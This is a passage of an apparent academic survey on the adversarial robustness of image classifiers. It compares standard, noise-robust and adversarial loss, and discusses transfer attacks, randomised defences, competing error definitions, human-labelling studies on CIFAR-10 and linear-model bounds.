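An adversary that isn't given f can sometimes learn it by querying the classifier. Diochnos and colleagues study simple classifiers that output "yes" only if every feature on a hidden list is present. With n features, an outsider who can submit inputs and see the outputs can recover the list in n queries. Each query switches off one feature and leaves all others on, and the output is "no" exactly when that feature is on the list. Neural networks are harder to recover, but secrecy is a weak defence if anyone can query the classifier.

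### Who moves first

In the training problem, the designer commits to f and the adversary replies. We can reverse the order. The adversary first commits to a plan that assigns a change to every pair (x, y), and the designer then picks the best f against that plan:

max over plans of min over f of Pr[ f is wrong under the plan ].

The designer now moves last, so this value cannot exceed the minimum over f of the adversarial loss, which is the value in the original order.

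*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) states a theorem from earlier work that the two values are equal if the designer can choose any classifier and the adversary's plan can use randomness. A best classifier and a best plan then exist, and neither side could do better by moving second.

Pinot and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for an adversary who incurs a small penalty for altering examples, either for each example altered or in proportion to the distance it is moved. With such a penalty, the original order always gives a strictly higher loss than the reversed one. They infer that an attack designed to work on every classifier must be weaker than one tailored to a particular classifier, and that training against one attack always leaves the classifier vulnerable to a different one.

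The two results are compatible. An adversary who faces no penalty for moving inputs can push every input towards the decision boundary, even where this causes no error. Pinot and colleagues show with two bell curves that these useless moves can leave the designer with no way to improve. When moves are penalised, the adversary stops making the useless ones, and the designer can exploit the inputs that are left in place.

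Both results concern the best possible f, but a trained network is not optimal. For a given f, an adversary who has to commit early usually does worse.

### One change for all inputs

If a rule assigns each example a Δ from the cube, its expected loss over D is at most the adversarial loss, whatever information the rule uses. On each example, the loss at the chosen Δ is at most the maximum over the cube, and averaging over D preserves this inequality.

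The simplest such rule applies the same Δ to all inputs. An adversary might have to work this way when placing a fixed pattern over a camera lens, for instance. The best single Δ achieves the left-hand side of

max_Δ E[ 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ] ≤ E[ max_Δ 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ],

and the full adversary achieves the right-hand side. The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average.

The gap can be large even for a linear classifier. Let half of the examples have each label, and let f have 3,072 weights equal to 1. The inputs are pixel values measured from mid-grey, so they can be negative. If every margin is above 0 but below 96, the standard loss is zero.

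A single Δ adds the same amount, the sum of its coordinates, to every weighted sum. If this amount is negative, it lowers the margins of the examples labelled +1 and raises the margins of those labelled −1. In the extreme case, darkening every pixel value by 8/255 subtracts about 96.4 from every weighted sum. The classifier then mislabels all the examples labelled +1 and none of the others, which gives a loss of 1/2. Brightening every value by 8/255 has the reverse effect and also gives a loss of 1/2. No single Δ can give a larger loss, because none lowers the margins for both labels.

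The full adversary darkens the images labelled +1 and brightens the images labelled −1, reaching a loss of 1. The only extra information it needs, compared with the adversary restricted to a single Δ, is the label of each example.

For other classifiers, a single Δ may cause almost no errors. Suppose D consists of 1,000 equally likely examples that lie far apart, and each example's cube contains a small region where f errs, in a different position relative to the cube's centre. If no two of these positions overlap, a single Δ causes an error on at most one example in 1,000. The adversarial loss is still 1 because every cube contains an error.

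### A change computed on a substitute classifier

An adversary who cannot inspect f can train a substitute g on similar data, compute the worst Δ for g, and apply it to f. Zhao lists this among the ways to attack a classifier with unknown parameters. This attack also picks one Δ per example, so its success rate against f cannot exceed the adversarial loss of f.

For linear classifiers, we can calculate how much the substitution weakens the attack. If g has weights v, the adversary chooses Δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(vᵢ). Each coordinate where v and w have the same sign lowers the margin of f by ε|wᵢ|, and each coordinate where the signs differ raises it by the same amount. If the weights in w all have the same magnitude and the signs of v and w agree on a fraction a of the coordinates, the margin falls by (2a − 1)·ε‖w‖₁.

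If half of the signs agree, the attack leaves the margin unchanged. If 60% agree, the margin falls by a fifth of the maximum. In the example with 3,072 weights, this is about 19, which is far below 96 but far above the standard deviation of 1 that random noise produces. An attack computed on a substitute that resembles f only slightly can therefore reduce the margin much more than noise does.

Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained with the min-max method. The network's accuracy was 46% (a loss of 54%) under the strongest attacks computed on the network itself, and 64% (a loss of 36%) under attacks without direct access to it. Both losses are only lower bounds on the adversarial loss, because a better search might have found more errors. These figures date from 2017, and Frank cites a later network with 71% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255.

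### A change chosen before the classifier draws its random numbers

Some classifiers use random numbers when they answer. Let r stand for these numbers and f_r for the classifier that results from them. The adversary may know how f_r depends on r, but it makes a difference whether the adversary also sees r before choosing Δ:

Δ chosen before the draw: E[ max_Δ avg_r 1{f_r(x + Δ) ≠ y} ]

Δ chosen after the draw: E[ avg_r max_Δ 1{f_r(x + Δ) ≠ y} ]

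If the adversary chooses the perturbation before r is drawn, the adversarial loss cannot exceed what it would be if the adversary chose afterwards, since an adversary that sees r can ignore it. If the adversary chooses after the draw, the loss is the average of the adversarial losses of the individual classifiers f_r. Randomness can therefore protect a classifier only if the adversary must choose before the draw.

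Suppose a coin toss selects one of two classifiers, each of which is wrong somewhere in the cube around an example. If the two wrong regions do not overlap, the adversary succeeds with probability 1/2 when it chooses Δ before the toss, and always succeeds when it chooses Δ after the toss. If the regions overlap, the adversary can choose a Δ that moves the example into the overlap, which succeeds whatever the result of the toss.

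Pinot and colleagues build on this idea with an adversary that knows the mixing probabilities but not the draw, which corresponds to the formula for Δ chosen before the draw. They combine a classifier with a second one that does well against the best attack on the first, so that attacks on one tend to fail on the other. In a small drawing, they show an adversary that can make the original classifier err on 8 points of one class. Retraining against the attack reduces this to 7 points. With an equal mixture, the adversary always causes errors on 2 points and causes errors on 9 others half of the time, for an average of 6.5 errors.

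They also tested a mixture on CIFAR-10. It used a network trained with the min-max method 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, the other 20%. Under an l-infinity attack with ε of about 0.031 that took the mixture into account, the mixture's accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for a single network trained with the min-max method. On unmodified images, the mixture's accuracy was 80% and the single network's was 83%. The gain under attack is sizeable, but it was measured against particular attacks, and Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no certified guarantee.

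They also prove that, when the adversary is penalised for attacking, for any deterministic classifier some mixture does better. Without the penalty, and if the designer can choose any classifier, the theorem in Frank's paper implies that the best randomised classifier is no better than the best deterministic one. Randomness can still help a designer who is limited to one family of classifiers, such as networks of a certain size. It never lowers the best achievable standard loss, as *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) points out for the families of classifiers it studies.

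Some kinds of randomness don't help against an adversary who chooses Δ before the random draw. If a linear classifier adds uniform noise to its input before classifying it, the worst Δ is the same for every draw, so both formulas give the same value. In the example with 3,072 weights, the worst change turns a margin of 3 into about −93, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 has almost no chance of making the margin positive again.

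### When the loss has no value

Adversarial loss is a probability, so the set of inputs on which the adversary wins must have a probability. The standard theory assigns probabilities to Borel sets, which are built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. The expansion of A is a union of closed cubes, one around each point of A. This union is usually uncountable, so it may not be Borel. Pydi and Jog prove that for every ε > 0 there is a Borel set whose expansion is not Borel. The adversarial loss of a classifier built on such a set may be undefined, even though its standard loss is defined.

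One repair is to require every coordinate to change by strictly less than ε. The cubes are then open, and any union of open sets is open and therefore Borel. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) compare the two versions in *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* and find that the open one is well defined from the start.

The other repair keeps the closed cubes but allows all universally measurable sets, not just Borel sets. A set is universally measurable if every probability distribution on the Borel sets determines a unique probability for it, once every subset of a probability-zero set is also given probability zero. Pydi and Jog show that the expansion of a Borel set is universally measurable. Awasthi and colleagues prove the same for the expansion of any universally measurable set, which they need because their argument expands sets several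 times in a row. The extended version of their paper corrects an error about measurability in the version first published.

The choice between open and closed cubes rarely changes the adversarial loss. Pydi and Jog show that the two expansions differ only by a set of volume zero, so the losses agree whenever the inputs have a probability density. Without a density, they can differ. For example, if every margin of a linear classifier equals ε‖w‖₁, the adversarial loss is 1 with closed cubes and 0 with open ones. For classifiers in practical use, the loss is well defined with either kind of cube. Linear classifiers and the usual neural networks compare a continuous score with a threshold, so one of their two regions is open and the other is closed, and the expansions of both are Borel sets.

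## Which answer counts as correct after the change

Noise-robust loss and adversarial loss both compare f(x + Δ) with y, the label of the input before the change. If a change makes a picture of a horse look like a dog, the correct answer is still "horse". Diochnos and colleagues sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare f(x + Δ) with. They found that some definitions use f(x) instead of y, and others use the true label of x + Δ.

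### Three definitions and an example on a line

The last comparison needs a true label for every possible input, including inputs that D never produces. Let c(x) be this label, so that y = c(x). With Δ limited to the cube, the three versions of adversarial loss are:

| Definition | Formula | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted instance | Pr[ some Δ gives f(x + Δ) ≠ c(x) ] | f does not recover the label of the original input |
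| Prediction change | Pr[ some Δ gives f(x + Δ) ≠ f(x) ] | f changes its answer |
| Error region | Pr[ some Δ gives f(x + Δ) ≠ c(x + Δ) ] | f is wrong about the changed input |

Nakkiran's losses use the corrupted-instance definition of error, while the noise radius of Franceschi and colleagues uses the prediction-change definition. Drawing Δ at random gives three versions of noise-robust loss, one for each definition.

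Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 10, the true label is +1 from 4 upwards, and f outputs +1 only from 7 upwards. Then f is wrong between 4 and 7, so the standard loss is 30%. Let the adversary move x by at most ε = 1. The adversary can change the output of f only for inputs between 6 and 8, so the prediction-change loss is 20%. The corrupted-instance loss is 40%, because f is already wrong on inputs between 4 and 7, and the adversary can push inputs between 7 and 8 below 7. The error-region loss is 50%, because the adversary can move any input between 3 and 8 to a point between 4 and 7, where f is wrong.

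Prediction change is lower than the standard loss here because it leaves out the inputs between 4 and 6, where f is wrong and its prediction doesn't change. The error-region loss also counts the inputs between 3 and 4, which can cross the true boundary without changing f's prediction. With uniform noise of the same size, prediction change is 5% and the other two losses are 30%. Those two equal the standard loss because the noise corrects as many answers as it makes wrong.

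### When the definitions agree

If f classifies x correctly, then f(x) = c(x), and the first two definitions compare f(x + Δ) with the same label. If no allowed change alters the true label, then c(x + Δ) = c(x), and the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide. When both conditions hold for every x, all three losses are equal.

A trained classifier usually violates the first condition, but the corrupted-instance and prediction-change losses still differ by at most the standard loss. With two labels, any change of answer within the cube produces at least one answer that differs from c(x), so the corrupted-instance loss is at least the prediction-change loss. The extra failures it counts are all inputs that f misclassifies before any perturbation.

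No such limit applies when the second condition is violated. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) that neither the corrupted-instance loss nor the error-region loss bounds the other. Suppose half of the inputs lie at 0 and half at 10, the true label changes from −1 to +1 at 0.5, the classifier f switches from −1 to +1 at 5, and ε = 1. The corrupted-instance loss is zero because f still outputs the original label after any allowed perturbation. The error-region loss is 50% because the inputs at 0 can be moved to 0.7, where the true label is +1 but f outputs −1.

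Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, carries the three definitions over to quantum classifiers, whose inputs are states of a physical system. Liu calls a change relevant if it alters the true class and irrelevant if it does not, and warns that mixing up the definitions has produced claims that only seem to contradict each other. Most of the analysis concerns one specified change per input, such as a given kind of noise, instead of the worst change in a ball. Let A be the ordinary accuracy, S the share of answers that stay the same under the change, and A′ the share of answers that match the original label afterwards. Liu's formula is

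A′ = A·S + (1 − A)(1 − S).

With two labels, the first term covers right answers that stay the same, and the second covers wrong answers that flip. If S is below one half, raising A lowers A′, so a more accurate classifier does worse under the change.

Liu states the formula for any number of classes, provided that the true labels and the classifier's answers are both evenly spread over them. Even with two classes, the formula also requires right and wrong answers to be equally likely to flip, a condition that an adversary breaks. For example, if f is right on 80% of inputs and the noise flips exactly the 20% of answers that are wrong, A′ is 100%, but the formula gives 68%.

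### Hidden lists of features

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on monotone conjunctions, which are classifiers that answer "yes" only when every feature on a required list is present. An input has 100 features, each present with probability 1/2, and the adversary switches features on or off. The researchers measured the average number of switches the adversary needs, rather than a loss.

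The learning algorithm FIND-S starts with all 100 features on its list and deletes a feature whenever a "yes" example lacks it. It received 7,232 examples per run, with 500 runs for each length of the true list. If the true list has 20 features, only about one example in a million is a "yes", so the algorithm almost never receives one and almost always keeps all 100 features. Its standard loss is still tiny because "no" is nearly always the correct answer.

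This classifier looks very robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, because a typical input lacks about 50 of the classifier's 100 features and the adversary has to switch on all the missing ones to get a "yes". Under the error-region definition, the adversary needs only about 10 switches, because switching on the missing features of the true list makes "yes" the correct answer while the classifier still outputs "no".

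The gap between the measures depends on the learner. A second algorithm keeps at most eight features on its list, and the three measures nearly coincide when the true list has 20 or more. This fits the paper's theorems, in which the first two measures grow with the length of the classifier's list and the error-region measure grows with the length of the shorter of the classifier's list and the true list.

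### The case for the error region, and the missing labels

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees that f misclassifies the input it receives. Under this definition, a classifier identical to c has zero loss, as it should. They also mention a stricter version, used by Suggala and colleagues, in which f(x + Δ) must differ from both c(x) and c(x + Δ). With two labels, this is the corrupted-instance definition restricted to changes that preserve the true label.

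The corrupted-instance definition is usually defended on practical grounds. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, note that the error-region loss typically cannot be measured, because nobody has labelled the changed inputs. They use the corrupted-instance definition for random noise too, and reject the prediction-change definition because a network that always gives the same wrong answer would have zero loss. The corrupted-instance loss can be computed from f and the label of x alone. It also applies to data in which the input does not determine the label, an advantage listed in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023). The error-region loss is undefined for such data, because c does not exist.

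Diochnos and colleagues answer that defining a loss is separate from estimating it, and that the other two definitions can serve as approximations. This is fair, but the missing labels can be a problem for learning as well as for scoring. Gourdeau and colleagues, who also prefer the error-region version, describe data in which the first two features are always equal. The true label equals either the first feature or the second, and no number of examples from D can reveal which. If an adversary flips one of the two features, the two possible labelings disagree on every input. Any classifier f therefore has an error-region loss of at least 50% under one of the labelings, although it is easy to learn an f with zero standard loss.

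### When ε is too large for the labels

The weakness of the corrupted-instance definition is that even a perfect classifier can have a positive adversarial loss. If f equals c on the line from 0 to 10, with the boundary at 4, the standard loss and the error-region loss are zero. The adversarial loss in Nakkiran's sense is 20%, because a perturbation can move any input between 3 and 5 across the boundary, where f correctly gives the other label. In general, the adversarial loss of a perfect classifier in this sense is the probability that the true label changes somewhere in the cube around x.

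In an extreme case given by Gourdeau and colleagues, the true label depends on whether the number of ones in a chosen set of bits is odd or even. Flipping any bit in the set changes the label, so an adversary who may flip one bit gives the perfect classifier an adversarial loss of 100%. If the labels are balanced, a classifier that always outputs "odd" has a loss of only 50%, so minimising adversarial loss would favour it over the perfect classifier.

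Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove that for some distributions, a radius slightly too large makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs, even if every input has a definite label and a gap separates the classes. They propose a separate radius for each training example, at most half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, so that the balls around examples with different labels cannot overlap. This removes contradictions within the sample, but the labels assigned inside a ball can still be wrong, because the true label can change well before the input reaches another example.

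### Do people still see the original label?

Whether 8/255 is small enough for CIFAR-10 is an empirical question. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks on attacked images in more than 200 runs and fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of training data. The predicted accuracy levelled off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic images.

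AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, made the research team's best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members, working at their own pace, labelled the altered version of each of these images with one of the ten classes and stated low or high confidence. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, did the same task. The three people then labelled the original versions.

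On average, the people gave the original label for about 64% of the altered images. Assuming they would be right on all of the other 7,371 images, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 was right on 44% of the altered images, which would give it 85% accuracy on the full set under the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the ceiling to altered images that no longer fit their labels. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same class as the network instead of the original label. If human judgement is the truth, the error-region definition would not count the network's answer on those images as a mistake. The other invalid images showed no clear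 object. Without the invalid images, the estimate of human accuracy rises to 96%.

A network without special training can be fooled by patterns that people ignore. A robust network has learned to ignore many of those patterns too, so a small change that fools it is more likely to have altered something people use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily. Attacks used in training can also make an image's label doubtful. One of Bartoldson and colleagues' training attacks turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, still labelled "horse".

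The study is good evidence that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, but the figure of 90% is much less certain. It depends on three raters from the research team and on an untested assumption about the 7,371 other images. The attack also doesn't explain every human error. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, which implies that they mislabelled at least a tenth of the originals. The 90% figure could also be wrong in the other direction, because the attacks targeted the network, and changes designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further.

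The close match with the predicted ceiling is partly luck. The formula behind the 90% has a limiting loss of 0.48 on attacked test images. Another formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted has a limit of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87% accuracy under their conversion from loss to accuracy. Both limits are extrapolated from networks with a robust accuracy below 75%.

No larger human study seems to have repeated the estimate. The closest check is an informal one described in Fort (2025), *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. A lecture audience saw two images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, that had been attacked with changes of at most 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the attacked classifier had. Two hand-picked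 images confirm that such cases exist, but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a larger experiment on whether robust networks draw the lines between classes where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with a participant's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were not small changes to photographs, so the experiment does not test the 90% estimate. But it suggests that a robust network's answer is a poor substitute for the missing label c(x + Δ), and that people are still needed to check labels inside the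 cube.

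## How the three losses compare for the same classifier

For every classifier f and every distribution D, adversarial loss is at least as large as both standard loss and noise-robust loss. On each example, adversarial loss takes the largest 0-1 score over the cube. This maximum can't be smaller than the score at Δ = 0, which gives standard loss, or the average score over the cube, which gives noise-robust loss. Both inequalities hold for each example, so they also hold on average over D.

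Adversarial loss never falls as ε grows, because a larger cube contains every change in a smaller one. At ε = 0 the input cannot change, so the three losses are equal.

Noise-robust loss can fall as ε grows. Suppose the input has a single coordinate, the example is at x = 0, and f errs only on inputs between 0.1 and 0.2. Uniform noise then causes an error with probability 0 at ε = 0.1, 0.25 at ε = 0.2 and 0.05 at ε = 1. The adversary succeeds at every ε above 0.1.

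The inequality between noise-robust and adversarial loss requires that the noise stay inside the adversary's cube. Gaussian noise can fall outside a cube of any size, so it can cause errors that an adversary inside the cube cannot.

### Standard and noise-robust loss have no fixed order

Let f(x) = sign(x), with an example at x = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. The noisy input is uniform between −0.4 and 0.6, so f outputs −1 with probability 0.4. An adversary can move the input to either side of zero, so it can make f output either label.

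| True label | Standard loss | Noise-robust loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Noise makes some correct predictions wrong and some wrong predictions correct. If a share q of the examples at 0.1 have the label −1, the standard loss is q and the noise-robust loss is 0.4 + 0.2q. Noise therefore raises the error rate if q is below one half and lowers it if q is above one half.

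For linear classifiers, the standard loss loosely bounds the noise-robust loss. The random term is symmetric, so an example that f classifies correctly has at most a 50% chance of error under noise, and one that f misclassifies has at least a 50% chance. If the standard loss is p, the noise-robust loss therefore lies between p/2 and (1 + p)/2, or between 1% and 51% when p = 2%. Nonlinear classifiers can violate these bounds. For example, if D consists of a few separate points and f errs at exactly those points, the standard loss is 1 and the noise-robust loss is 0.

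If an ordinary neural network has a noise-robust loss of exactly zero, then for almost every example the adversary can at best reach the decision boundary, not cross it. The network compares a continuous score with a threshold, so if the score is strictly on the wrong side at one point of the cube, it is also on the wrong side in a small region of positive volume around that point. Random noise lands in that region with positive probability, so the noise-robust loss can be zero only if almost no example has such a point.

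In practice this is little help, because nobody can measure the loss that finely. With 3,072 coordinates, a misclassified region half as wide as the cube in every coordinate fills about one part in 10⁹²⁵ of the cube's volume.

### Boundary risk

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, call the difference between adversarial and standard loss the boundary risk. It is the probability that f labels x correctly but gives the wrong label somewhere in the cube around x. Examples that f misclassifies without any perturbation count fully in both losses, so they cancel.

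Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use the same quantity under the name "boundary error" and write

adversarial loss = standard loss + boundary risk.

In the table above, the boundary risk is 1 for the label +1 and 0 for the label −1. It is 0 for −1 because f already misclassifies the unperturbed input, so this value does not show that f is robust. A classifier that always outputs +1 also has zero boundary risk, whatever its standard loss is.

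An example by Zhang and colleagues shows that a classifier with a lower standard loss can have a much higher boundary risk. Inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between −1 and +1 in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has zero standard loss, but its boundary risk and adversarial loss are both 1 because every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always outputs +1 has a standard loss of 1/2, no boundary risk and an adversarial loss of 1/2.

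The two classifiers have the same noise-robust loss. The noisy input is uniform over an interval of length 2ε, which covers equal lengths of both kinds of stripe if the pattern continues past 0 and 1. The classifier that follows the stripes therefore errs half the time under noise, as the constant one does.

Zhang and colleagues built a training method, TRADES, on this sum. It minimises a smooth substitute for each part, with an adjustable weight on the second. The first term compares the classifier's output at x with the label y, and the second compares the output at x with the output after the worst change. The second term doesn't use the label, so it measures prediction change as defined in the previous section. In the stripes example, a small weight leads to the classifier that follows the stripes and a large weight leads to the constant classifier.

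For trained networks, the boundary risk is often the larger part of the adversarial loss. According to Javanmard and Mehrabi, the best CIFAR-10 result at ε = 8/255 without additional training data was 60% robust accuracy with 85% standard accuracy. That is a standard loss of 15% and a boundary risk of about 25%. The true boundary risk could be higher, because attacks may miss errors.

Their own theory covers data generated by a fixed rule that spreads a few hidden numbers over many coordinates. If the rule stretches the hidden numbers strongly enough as n grows, the classifier with the lowest standard loss also comes arbitrarily close to the lowest adversarial loss, and the gap between the lowest standard loss and the lowest adversarial loss shrinks to zero. But they also construct a classifier for such data whose boundary risk stays above a fixed constant, so these data make a low boundary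 risk possible but don't guarantee it for every f.

### How large the gap is for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the adversary lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, while uniform noise moves it by a random amount with standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√3. The adversary's shift is √3·‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times that standard deviation. If the classifier has 3,072 weights, all equal to 1, and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 and the standard deviation is about 1. If every margin lies between 5 and 96, the standard loss is then zero, the noise-robust loss is below one in a million and the adversarial loss is 1.

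The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ determines how much worse the adversary is than noise. It equals 1 if only one weight is nonzero, and its maximum is √n, when all weights have the same magnitude. If k weights have the same magnitude and the others are zero, the ratio is √k, so coordinates that f ignores don't add to the gap. The weights (2, −1, 0.5) give 3.5/2.29, or about 1.53, which is not far below the maximum of 1.73 for three coordinates.

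Franceschi and colleagues compare their noise radius, at which uniform noise changes the answer with probability q, with the adversarial radius, the smallest ε at which some change in the cube does. In the l-infinity case, their first theorem gives

C₁(q) · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ≤ noise radius / adversarial radius ≤ C₂(q) · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂

for all q below a fixed limit. The factors C₁ and C₂ depend on q but not on x, on the weights or on n.

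The proof estimates the size of the random term in the weighted sum. When the noise is small, a bound on the term's average square implies that the term rarely exceeds the margin, which gives the left-hand inequality. For the right-hand inequality, Franceschi and colleagues apply the Paley–Zygmund inequality to the squared random term. By this result, a positive random quantity exceeds a given fraction of its mean reasonably often unless its values vary enormously, so errors become common once the noise is large enough.

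The normal approximation gives a constant of about 0.80 at q = 1.5%, so the noise radius is about 0.80 · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the adversarial radius. For an example with margin 3 and 3,072 weights of 1, the adversarial radius is about 0.25/255 per coordinate and the noise radius is about 11/255, or 44 times as large. If only one weight is nonzero, the noise radius is 1/(1 − 2q), or 1.03, times the adversarial radius, so it makes little difference whether the perturbation is random or adversarial.

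Classifiers with unequal weights can also have a large gap. Franceschi and colleagues prove that if the direction of w is random, the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ approaches √(2/π) · √n, which is about 80% of the maximum. With n = 3,072, this gives a ratio of about 44, compared with a maximum of about 55.

### When the boundary is nearly flat

A neural network has no single weight vector, but its decision boundary may be approximately flat near the data. Franceschi and colleagues make this precise with two parallel planes on either side of the boundary point nearest to x. The network classifies inputs on the near side of the first plane the same way as x, and inputs beyond the second plane differently. The boundary can have any shape between the planes. If the planes lie at 1 − γ and 1 + γ times the distance from x to the nearest boundary point, the theorem still holds with both bounds loosened by those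 factors. The gradient of the network's score at that boundary point replaces w.

The flatness has to extend as far as the noise does. In a typical direction, that distance is tens or hundreds of times the distance to the boundary, so the assumption is much stronger than the paper's word "locally" suggests. However, the result still holds if the condition fails for a small share of random changes.

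Franceschi and colleagues first tested their estimate on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. On 1,000 test images, they increased the noise radius until 1.5% of noisy copies changed the classifier's answer. With one fitted constant, the estimate closely matched the measured radii for noise drawn from many kinds of ball, including the cube.

They then applied the estimate with the same constant to VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images, and it again fitted well. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the estimated noise radius for the cube is about 160 times the adversarial radius. They had to estimate the adversarial radius with an attack, so the true factor is larger if the attack missed any closer errors.

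A third test shows where the assumption of a typical direction fails. Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet images and predicted a ratio between ½√n and 2√n, this time in l2 distance. The prediction was roughly right, but the ratio often exceeded the upper limit for images with many white pixels. They suggest that white pixels tend to belong to the background, so their positions are related to the direction of the boundary.

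Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) gave earlier evidence for flat boundaries in *Robustness of classifiers*. They proved that if the boundary curves little enough, a change in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the shortest adversarial change to change the label. If the adversary can choose the best combination of m random directions, the factor drops to √(n/m). They measured this second factor on 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and data set, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of n. The average was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted value.

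That is very good agreement, although it doesn't cover the fully random case, m = 1. Measuring the curvature directly was too difficult in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues drew flat slices through the boundary instead. In these slices, the boundary bent little except where the regions of three classes met.

### From an error rate under noise to a nearby error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reason in the opposite direction. They start from the error rate under noise and calculate how close the nearest error must be. They use Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate, and they measure distance in l2. For a linear classifier, the chance of error at a correctly classified x is Φ(−distance/σ), where the distance runs from x to the decision boundary. Solving for the distance gives

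distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(error rate),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

Suppose that noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.1 · 2.33, or 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, but the length of the noise does. In a CIFAR-10 image, the typical length is 0.1 · √3,072, or 5.54, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. With only three coordinates, the typical length would be 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error, so the adversary would have no such advantage.

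The same calculation works for uniform noise and the cube. If noise with ε = 8/255 causes a 1% error rate in a linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, an adversary needs to change each value by only about 0.2/255 to cause an error. To be safe from an adversary at 8/255, the example would need a margin of 96 standard deviations of the noise, where the chance of a random error is effectively zero. Ford and colleagues similarly note that under larger Gaussian noise, with σ = 0.6, a linear model's error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error could be more than 5.0 away.

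They tested this formula on five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images, one trained ordinarily, one trained on Gaussian noise and one trained with the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues. The other two classified ImageNet images, one trained ordinarily and one trained on noise. For each test image, they found the σ that gives a 1% error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient and returns to the allowed region whenever it leaves.

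Most results lay close to the linear prediction. The network with min-max training deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted from its performance in noise. The plotted points were medians over groups of 50 images, and the search stopped at a distance of 1, so the fit shows less about individual images and very distant errors. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error toward one particular wrong class at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class succeeded at only 0.024.

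The agreement makes adversarial errors less mysterious. If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image and its boundary is roughly flat, we should expect an error at about the distance where attacks find one. Many images have at least a small error rate under noise. In a network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested with σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. If the boundary were flat, each of those images would have an error within a distance of 0.31.

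But this argument depends on the boundary being flat. Nearly all Gaussian noise vectors with σ = 0.1 have a length close to 5.54. A classifier could therefore be right everywhere within 5.7 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond, and still have an error rate of 1% under this noise. Its nearest error would be 25 times farther away than the linear formula predicts.

Ford and colleagues prove a result that needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary, but it applies to noisy images. If noise causes errors at a rate below one half, at least half of the noisy copies are within a distance of −σ · Φ⁻¹(error rate) from an error, though the original image can be much farther from any error.

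The relation does not hold in one of their own tests. An MNIST network with min-max training withstands small changes, apparently because it has learned to turn each pixel black or white. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. This is consistent with the inequality between noise-robust and adversarial loss, because such noise moves almost a third of the pixels by more than 0.3, the limit used in the network's training. But a threshold on every pixel is far from linear, so robustness inside the cube need not extend to larger noise.

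The linear account also takes the error rate under noise as given. It converts one measure of robustness into another but doesn't explain why ordinary training leaves the decision boundary so close to the data.

### The dimension of what a network accepts

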